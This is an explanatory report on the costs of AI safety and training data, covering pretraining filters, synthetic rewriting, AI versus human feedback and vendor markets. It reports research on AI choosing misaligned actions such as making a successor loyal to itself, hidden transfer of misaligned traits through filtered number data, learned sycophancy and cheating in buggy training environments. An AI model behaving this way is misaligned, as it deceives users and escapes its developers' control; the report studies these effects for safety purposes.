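Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewriting kept the facts and changed the setting. One web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short factual caption. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

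Before the mathematics training, nearly all harmful requests failed regardless of the models' pretraining text, so a developer who tested only the finished assistant would have seen no reason to pay for better text. The models trained on the improved text did about as well as the others on standard tests of ability. The evidence is mixed on whether they refuse too many innocent requests. The paper's introduction reports a modest effect, but its results section reports none.

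Rewriting text takes more computation than filtering it. An 8-billion-parameter model generated the rewritten text, more than 100 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes at least six. Each rewritten token therefore took about 16 billion operations to generate, more than the 10 billion needed to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. Rewriting adds proportionally less computation when the model being trained is larger. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating the same text would add about 7% to the computation needed to train on it.

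The warning tags also let the model avoid continuations likely to lead to unsafe text. Checking several continuations at every step takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, which is a performance tax in Leike's sense.

### Text about AI itself

Web text contains many novels, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model learns from these texts how an AI is supposed to act. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model took about 20,000 H100 hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour.

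The first of four models was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, keyword lists were used to remove documents about AI and about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, and this cut 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on unfiltered text with about 1% model-written documents added. The third model's added documents show AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's show them behaving well.

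The test offers two actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training. The added documents covered situations from only one of the two sets of questions.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
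|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding a far smaller amount of text about well-behaved AI helped much more. The difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added text chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

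A developer could also add the documents late. When 500 million tokens of them were added in the last 1% of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose badly 15.2% of the time without the instruction. Adding about ten times as many throughout training lowered this only to 13.2%. Developers can try the late version on an existing model with little extra training.

The average score on seven tests of ability was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45 to 47% for those with added documents. The lower scores may reflect a real performance tax, but each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance. Choosing an action from a list is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The added documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

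### Why some toxic text can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a mechanism for the failure of simple filtering. A model represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

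entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. Suppose toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with medical language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction, and it may start to get medicine wrong.

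In a toy model with 12 patterns to learn and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They also trained billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of models trained on some 4chan text than from models trained on none.

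The table shows the toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a set of prompts called ToxiGen. Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from toxicity while the model generates text.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
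| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic once both received the same correction, whichever kind was used. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. *Alignment Pretraining* reports one similar result. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made bad choices less often than the unfiltered model.

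This is not a good reason to stop filtering. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. The models were small and trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens. Those with 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, so a fairer comparison would have added an equal amount of clean text to the other models. The gain from imitation, a standard part of post-training, was less than two points. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also turn off the steering, leaving the more toxic version.

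O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain how these findings fit with their own success. A precise fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can still do it after examples are removed. The hypothesis fits most of the evidence, although the 14-point improvement from removing text about AI shows that filtering can sometimes change behaviour too.

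### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a tax or the purpose?

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking skills before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

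Moonshot AI applied this filter after the original pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already learned from its own corpus. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company removed security material from midtraining and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept general programming tasks in both. The hacking skill had grown as a by-product of that training, which may explain why so much of it survived. An attacker with the released model would fail on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, and would succeed far more often than with Kimi K3.

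Refusals were not a reliable alternative to filtering. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

The loss of 9.5 points is a performance tax if hacking is one of the abilities that an "equally capable" rival must match. It seems wrong to count hacking, because Moonshot set out to reduce that skill. But the loss still leaves defenders worse off, since they use the same skill to find flaws in old software before criminals do, and Moonshot itself argues that open models are useful for such work.

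The tax should exclude the intended loss of dangerous skill but include any damage to legitimate work, even work that uses that skill. Moonshot's comparison covers only exploits, so we can't tell from it how much the cuts hurt defensive security or ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to measuring the tax by running general tests, and they found almost no damage outside biology.

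A company that keeps its weights private can reduce the tax further. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing knowledge, since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This ability is useful to a company that can check who its customers are, but it is a safety weakness in a model anyone can download.

### What people would charge for the same work

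Filtering is affordable because it can be automated. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus contained about 499 million documents, and their keyword screen flagged about 43 million. The table prices each human judgment at $3.75, the earlier estimate for five minutes of a generalist's time, and human writing at Kandpal and Raffel's figure of $1.6 million per billion tokens.

| Work | Cost if people did it |
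|---|---|
| Judge every document in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus | $1.9 billion |
| Judge only the documents that the keywords flagged | $160 million |
| Label 10,000 examples to train a classifier | $37,500 |
| Rewrite 100 billion tokens, as in *Safety Pretraining* | $160 million |
| Write 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI | $0.8 million |

O'Brien and colleagues did the work in the top row by machine for $5,760, with more errors than careful people would make. Only the smaller jobs are realistic for people. Even these jobs would cost more if specialists did them, and the writing rate assumes minimum wage and no research.

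Removing dangerous knowledge is the kind of filtering that most clearly needs paid human judgment, because someone has to know which facts are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues relied on hazardous papers and test questions that another team had spent more than $200,000 to assemble, about 35 times the cost of running the filter. Part of that money paid for the test questions, and later developers can reuse both the questions and the papers.

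The improvements in behaviour needed far less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models wrote the documents, and a model wrote the test questions from published material on AI safety. In *Safety Pretraining*, models did the rewriting after the researchers read examples and adjusted the instructions. The paper attributes the classifier's 10,000 labels to GPT-4 in one place and to experts in another, but even at $100 each, expert labels would have cost only $1 million. These methods still depended on human writing, but the researchers got nearly all of it free from the web.

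## Can model-written or openly licensed data replace paid data?

Models already supply many of the judgments and examples that developers used to buy from people. A comparison costs a dollar or more from a person and about a cent from a model, and in several experiments assistants trained on model labels were as good as those trained on human labels. Openly licensed text is a weaker substitute for the scraped web because there is much less of it.

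### Constitutional AI

AI feedback means judgments that a model makes in place of a human annotator. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers start with a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful. They give it prompts that crowd workers wrote to provoke bad answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model usually complies.
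2. They ask the model to criticise its answer according to a principle from a short list, the "constitution", and then to rewrite the answer. They repeat this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
4. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
5. They combine those choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a scoring model on both, and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

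The constitution had only about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. This was partly because the researchers' goal had changed. Earlier workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the old model learned to evade. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

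With this method, a developer that changes its mind about evasiveness can edit a sentence and rerun the labelling, instead of commissioning new human labels and waiting for them.

Anthropic kept paying people for helpfulness comparisons, which improve the product, but used AI feedback to automate the harm labels. Harm labels are used only for safety, so they count towards the alignment tax even under its strictest definition. AI feedback therefore reduced that part of the tax first.

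### Human and AI feedback compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. They trained the same small model separately with human feedback and with AI feedback. To get an AI label, they showed a larger model two answers and measured how likely it was to reply "1" or "2". Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. People then judged the trained models.

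| Result | Before feedback | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimate that a label costs about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Combining model and human feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

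The price gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10 in 2026, and that of a label from a leading model at less than a cent. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would cost $5.3 million at the earlier estimate of $3.75 each, but less than $14,200 from a model. The textbook describes human data as noisy but low in bias. A model's errors are more dangerous in this respect, because a model that favours long or flattering answers will do so consistently, and buying more of its labels won't average out the error.

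### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons give people and models the same number of examples to label, which hides the difference in price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two at equal budgets. They assumed $1.30 for a human-labelled example, based on what Anthropic paid crowd workers in 2022. An example written and judged by models cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, and another model judged the fine-tuned models' answers.

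The synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and no human dataset beat it at $1,000 or less. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 human examples, the best human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarisation. Training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on $300 of human examples cut the share of its summaries that beat the reference from 41% to 20%, and the share recovered only after about $7,800.

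However, adding more synthetic data eventually stops helping. When the budget for synthetic data rose to $1,000, Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A single 8-billion-parameter model had written all the examples, so Olmo 3 probably learned little that was new from the additional ones.

Judging the helpfulness conversations cost $1,053, compared with $16 for writing them, because Banerjee and colleagues took the majority of 32 votes on each pair. With a single vote, each example would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been less reliable.

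The experiment is stronger evidence for replacing routine crowd work than for replacing specialists. It tested helpfulness and summaries, with a model as the judge, but not refusals or behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A lawyer's comparison costs far more than $1.30, but it may contain information that an 8-billion-parameter model can't produce.

### What developers disclose

Developers now say they mix human and model judgment, but they don't give the proportions. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses its constitution to generate conversations, write answers that fit its values and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. Anthropic still hires crowd workers to select preferred responses and test safety.

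*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar practices at Chinese developers. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubric-guided training data and a model that grades tasks whose answers can't easily be checked. GLM-5's developers use written criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey notes that companies often document these practices only partly, so outsiders cannot calculate how much human labour they still involve.

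One experiment on long research reports suggests why companies keep some human data. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write a separate marking scheme for each question. Schemes learned from human preferences matched people's choice of report about 65% of the time, compared with 61% for schemes learned from a model judge's scores. Combining the two signals, with human preference as the main one, gave the best results.

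### Sending only the hard cases to people

Simply pooling human and model labels works badly. When Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two sources, the mixture usually did worse than the better source alone. On summarisation, Meta's Llama 3.1 won 52 to 56% of comparisons with mixed data, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Pooling uses human effort on cases the model would have got right anyway.

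*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find an AI labeler's probable mistakes. GPT-4o first picks the better answer in every pair, and the researchers train a scoring model on these labels. If the scoring model gives the chosen answer a much higher score, the label is probably right. If it gives the rejected answer a much higher score, the label is probably wrong and software can reverse it. People label difficult pairs between these extremes. The researchers then train a new scoring model on the most reliable AI labels and the human labels, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

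GPT-4o's labels matched human preference 74.7% of the time on Anthropic's public comparisons. After people had labelled 6% of the data, the scoring model reached 89.6% accuracy. Repeating the process without human labels left accuracy at about 75%. An assistant trained on the corrected data beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for all-human labels and 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels alone.

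Suppose a developer needs 100,000 comparisons and pays one cent for each AI label:

| Method | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything at $3.75 | 100,000 | $375,000 |
| People label the hardest 6% at $3.75 | 6,000 | $23,500 |
| Three people and a reviewer check the hardest 6%, at $17.81 | 6,000 | $107,900 |

The bottom row is the better guide for safety data, because hard cases deserve more care. It still shows a 71% saving, not counting the cost of retraining the scoring model.

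Google has reported an even larger reduction. Its experiment, summarised in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels on borderline cases and brought a small model 55 to 65% closer to the experts' judgments. Even at $100 each, 450 expert labels would cost $45,000, compared with $375,000 for 100,000 crowd labels at $3.75 each.

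Another approach uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the AI judge's bias and then corrects its other labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that this also beats simple mixing.

### Copying a stronger model

A small developer can also avoid paying people to write demonstrations by using distillation, which means fine-tuning its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Stanford's Alpaca team did this in 2023 for less than $500 in fees to OpenAI. Its 52,000 examples would have cost $1.17 million at the generalist rate of $22.50 per example. But imitation also copies the stronger model's weaknesses, and LIMA beat Alpaca with 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

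Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about 940,000 demonstrations from public datasets and new model-written examples. Generalists would have charged about $21 million to write that many. GPT-4o judged many of the comparisons between responses. The resulting models outscored Meta's own assistant versions of Llama 3.1, which started from the same pretrained models.

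In the institute's later *Olmo 3* recipe, having stronger models write the answers for comparisons did not by itself improve the trained model. The model improved once the team made sure that the better answer in each pair was clearly better than the worse one. One way to do this, called delta learning, pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and needs no judge. Combining such pairs with GPT-judged ones gave the best overall results.

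This recipe replaced annotators with computing. The Olmo team spent 4.9 million GPU hours on synthetic data, which would cost about $9.8 million at $2 per GPU hour. Distillation is cheapest for a developer who needs only a few thousand examples from a model that someone else paid to build.

Contracts limit the use of model-written data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Open models have milder conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, allows developers to train on the model's output but requires them to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Restrictions can also come from the prompts. Banerjee and colleagues plan to release their synthetic data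 for non-commercial use only, because their prompts used descriptions of imaginary users that carry the same restriction.

### Hidden traits

Model-written data can pass on a model's traits even when its visible content doesn't show them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

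The researchers repeated the test with a teacher that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. A student trained on numbers from a normal teacher gave almost none.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The numbers reflect how the teacher has changed, even though they are meaningless to a human reader.

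Preference tuning may pass on traits even when the models don't share a base model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 models learned to agree with users from comparisons with neutral content. The tests included pairs of answers from Qwen 3 and Olmo 2 models.

These results weaken the case for inspecting synthetic data by eye or with a filter for harmful words. A buyer also needs to know which model wrote the data and how that model behaves. Vendors who sell model output as expert work hide this information. Human demonstrations can also teach bad habits, but not through the mechanism Cloud and colleagues describe, which needs a teacher with nearly the same weights as the student.

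### Model collapse

Models trained repeatedly on model output can lose variety, an effect known as model collapse. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that generated text converges on typical patterns, and that each generation of models trained on the previous one's output becomes less varied.

Rare material can vanish when models train on other models' output. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a dialect word, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents that sample the previous model's output faithfully. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If so, later models can't recover it from that data. Real models also overproduce common phrases, which speeds up the loss.

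Mixing in human-written text can reduce model collapse, as can generating synthetic text from human-written sources. *BeyondWeb* (2025) takes the second approach, using a model to rephrase web pages, and reports better coverage and diversity than generating text from scratch, at lower cost. Collapse is therefore more a reason to keep a supply of human text than to ban synthetic text.

### Should open projects spend most of their computing on data?

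Idahl argues that open projects should devote at least 80% of their computing to selecting, rewriting and generating data. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) sets out the calculation. If better data lets a model reach the same ability with m times less training, then

largest share worth spending on data = 1 − 1/m

If a training run costs $6 million on ordinary data and better data makes training six times as efficient, the run costs $1 million on the better data. The developer can then spend up to $5 million, or 83% of the original budget, on the data without losing money. Idahl cites gains of six to nine times, which put the limit at 83 to 89%, so the recommended 80% leaves a margin.

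The formula gives an upper limit on spending, but the best amount may be far lower. FineWeb's educational filter was one of the projects with a roughly eightfold gain. Its experiments took 80,000 GPU hours in total, or 1.6% of a large training run by the article's estimate. That is a good reason to build such a filter, but it doesn't show that spending fifty times as much would bring a further gain. The comparisons also use different baselines. Olmo 3's sixfold gain, for example, is relative to a model that another company trained with a different recipe.

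Idahl's stronger point is that a good dataset can train models for years, while a model may be out of date within months. An open project can also share its data with everyone.

Generating text is much cheaper than paying people to write it. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus of 75 billion tokens, took 16,044 GPU hours including development, of which 6,145 produced the final text. At $2 an hour, that is about $430 per billion tokens, or $160 for the final production alone, plus the cost of calls to Google's Gemini. Arcee's 8 trillion synthetic tokens cost about $250 per billion on the same basis. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, paying people to write a billion tokens would cost $1.6 million.

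Almost all the reported gains are in capability, so most of this spending falls outside the alignment tax.

### Openly licensed text

Synthetic text still derives from human writing, much of it copied without permission. Openly licensed data avoids that problem because it consists of text that is in the public domain or licensed for free reuse, such as government documents, old books, Wikipedia and some scientific papers.

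Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated the replacement cost of training text, also helped build the Common Pile (2025), which collects eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. The team used it to train two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one and two trillion tokens. Both performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which Meta trained with similar amounts of computing on largely unlicensed text. The Comma models did better on academic knowledge and code than on everyday common sense, probably because open sources contain few casual conversations and hobby sites.

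Comma shows that training only on openly licensed text need not reduce performance much at that scale. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models train on far more text. Common Corpus (2025), a multilingual collection from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens, or 14% as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. KL3M (2025), which has an unusually strict copyright policy, contains more than 132 million documents, many of them legal and governmental. The collections overlap, so adding their sizes would overstate the supply.

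Openly licensed text is free, but somebody has to check the licences. A website may openly license its photographs but not its articles, or a user may upload someone else's book under a licence they had no right to grant. For the web portion of the Common Pile, the team manually checked the 1,000 largest sites that appeared to have open licences and kept 537. At $3.75 a site, that work would cost $3,750. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each site at $400 an hour, with the usual vendor mark-up, it would cost $150,000. Either amount is small compared with the cost of a training run, but the cost of checking millions of small sites this way would not be.

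Like licence fees, this work stays outside the narrow alignment tax.

### Donated examples

Volunteers can also write post-training data. The 2023 OpenAssistant project gathered 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 people. About 69,600 of the messages were assistant replies. At $22.50 each, those replies alone would have cost nearly $1.6 million.

Volunteers are self-selected, however. In OpenAssistant's own survey, 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. This group can write good answers about programming, but its views on what counts as offensive may not represent those of other users. A project also can't easily ask volunteers to read thousands of descriptions of abuse, as the Kenyan annotators did.

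Feedback that people leave for other reasons is even less reliable. Banerjee and colleagues tested a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models did worse after training on it. A joke or an early reply can earn a high score without being helpful. Large companies can get better data from their own customers. Anthropic may train on chats when users send feedback or give permission, which an open project without a popular product can't do.

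### What still needs people

Before a model can label data, someone has to decide what values the labels should reflect. Anthropic sought comments on Claude's constitution from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. Writing ten principles or a long document costs much less than collecting a million labels, but a mistake in them can affect every label the model produces. Annotators disagree about harm partly because people in general do, and a model judge can settle those disagreements only by following a rule that someone chose.

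People also have to check the judge. The judge that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data agreed with its own majority verdict 92% of the time, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task to test the separate judge that scored the finished models. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points. Checking 1,000 would cut the error to about three points and cost $17,810 at the careful rate of $17.81 per comparison. A developer would have to repeat the check for each subject and each new judge.

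Expert work is the hardest to replace. A program can test whether software runs, but not whether a legal strategy suits a client or a research report leaves out the decisive study. A model can grade a medical answer against criteria written by a physician, but if the model also writes the criteria, the developer still needs a physician to check whether any are missing.

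## Do data costs leave safe development to a few firms?

Data costs explain little about why so few firms build leading models, and even less about why some of those firms neglect safety. An expensive dataset could concentrate AI development in general if it kept poorer firms from building competitive models. It could also concentrate safe development if poorer firms built models anyway but skipped the data that makes models behave well. The second outcome is more dangerous because the public gets models without the safety work.

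### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Most of the cost of a dataset doesn't depend on how many customers will use the model trained on it. If a competitive model needs a dataset that costs $50 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $50 billion a year and 50% for a firm that earns $100 million.

Since data can be copied, firms can also share it. The table shows how much each firm would pay, and what percentage of its revenue that is, if ten firms pooled their money. One of the ten has $50 billion in revenue and the others have $100 million each.

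| Arrangement | Large firm pays | Each small firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm buys its own dataset | $50 million (0.1%) | $50 million (50%) |
| Ten firms split one dataset equally | $5 million (0.01%) | $5 million (5%) |
| Ten firms split one dataset by revenue | $49.1 million (0.1%) | $98,000 (0.1%) |

The same arithmetic explains why a poor firm might skip safety. If a tenth of the $50 million pays for safety-only data, either firm would save $5 million by leaving that data out. The large firm would hardly notice the saving, but the small firm would free up 5% of its revenue. It can't cut the other $45 million without making its product worse.

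Real purchases are fixed costs of this kind. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent, at about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million. OpenAI pays for each copy once and reuses it for later models, along with records of earlier training runs. It only has to add to a stock that a newcomer would have to build from nothing.

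Leading laboratories spend much more. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, which is ten years' revenue for the small firm.

But a small firm doesn't have to match that. Barber and Denain heard from one researcher about contracts for RL environments worth $300,000 to $500,000. A firm with $100 million in annual revenue that spent $500,000 every quarter would be spending 2% of its revenue. It would get far less data than OpenAI, but that matters much less if it only wants to build a good assistant for accountants than if it wants to compete across every profession.

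### If developers had to pay for all their text

The strongest numerical evidence that data costs concentrate development in a few firms comes from *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. For ten companies that had recently trained large models, Kandpal and Raffel compared the replacement cost of the training text with the company's annual revenue. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of the companies and total revenue for three. They conclude that if companies had to pay the writers, only the wealthiest could still train leading models.

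The comparison has the same weakness as replacement cost, since nobody would buy trillions of tokens at that price. It also measures a dataset that a company can use for years against a single year's revenue, and AI revenue is growing so fast that the percentages soon go out of date. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at $23.7 billion, would cost it 73% of a year's revenue, or about 15% a year over five years, which is expensive but conceivable. The same corpus would take 237 years of revenue for the firm with $100 million a year.

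So the point about inequality holds even though the percentages don't. A rule that made every developer pay the full cost of writing its training data would leave very few developers. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge this objection to their position, writing that forced payment "might reinforce monopolies rather than democratize AI".

Legal risk has a similar but smaller effect. American copyright damages depend on how many works a company copied, and hardly at all on the company's size. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case and still list its shares, but the same payment would bankrupt almost any start-up. A small firm may not survive until the verdict. ROSS Intelligence, a legal-search company, announced in December 2020 that it was closing because a lawsuit from Thomson Reuters had left it unable to raise money. It lost its appeal in that case in September 2026. Smaller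 developers can avoid the worst of this risk by not using pirated books, but they still face uncertainty about fair use.

### Exclusive contracts

If exclusive rights to an RL environment sell for 4.5 times the ordinary price, the middle of the range given earlier, the vendor earns more by selling exclusively unless at least five customers would buy the shared version. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so a vendor may well expect fewer than five buyers for the most specialised environments. It would then sell to whichever rich laboratory wants the environment most, and smaller laboratories couldn't buy it at all.

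Some training data is never sold. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from its own users' activity, and that software companies work directly with particular laboratories. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling for biology work, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. These companies know the less obvious details of their products better than any vendor that copies the screens. A start-up without users or well-known partners has to buy the vendor's copy.

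### What happened after Meta bought into Scale AI

A rich firm might also take over a data vendor and stop it from serving rivals. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 looked like a test of whether this would happen, but Scale's customers left before Meta could cut them off. *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025), citing Reuters, says that Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year and had reportedly decided to leave. The customers seem to have worried less about losing supply than about Meta learning what they were working on.

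Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer first signalled that the company would keep working with Scale AI. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was leaving, but said it had started winding down the work before the Meta deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

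Rivals were ready to take Scale's work. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that former Scale customers may account for part of the rise. Scale survived too, and *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that 2025 was its best year for revenue. Scale has since moved towards corporate and government customers, and in early December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team serving AI laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

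This history is evidence against the idea that developers are stuck with their vendors. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count that gives four American companies more than 75% of the market, and argues that their accumulated know-how makes it too costly to switch. But Google and OpenAI switched within months, and new vendors keep appearing, which suggests that the market is easy to enter even though it is concentrated. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* also describes America's advantage in specialised data as "rapidly vanishing" after the breach at Mercor.

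Large customers have an advantage over small ones in dealing with data vendors. Google could replace a $200 million supplier because every other vendor wanted the contract. A start-up with a $300,000 order may have to wait until the vendor's experts are free.

### Why computing is the larger barrier

Free data would barely change the budget of a firm that wants to build a leading model. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing in 2026 at around $19 billion. If a rival spent the same amount on computing and $1 billion on human data, free data would cut the combined cost by 5%. A firm that can raise $19 billion for computing can probably raise another $1 billion for data.

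Smaller developers can also buy from the same vendors as the leaders. Mercor's customers include Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, two newer laboratories, according to The Information. Both are well funded, so a university group or a ten-person company may not have the same access. Such groups can use Prime Intellect's public hub, where people share RL environments. Johannes Hagemann, one of the company's founders, says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that it wants start-ups and newer laboratories to have the kind of infrastructure that the big ones keep to themselves.

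But free environments vary in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are hastily generated and too buggy to use. A bad environment is worse than none if the model learns to cheat in it. It also wastes computing power that a small developer can hardly spare.

Chinese laboratories have bought American data too. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis believes Surge AI's environments contributed a great deal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Appen, an old Australian data-labelling company, has increasingly turned to Chinese model builders for revenue, according to The Information.

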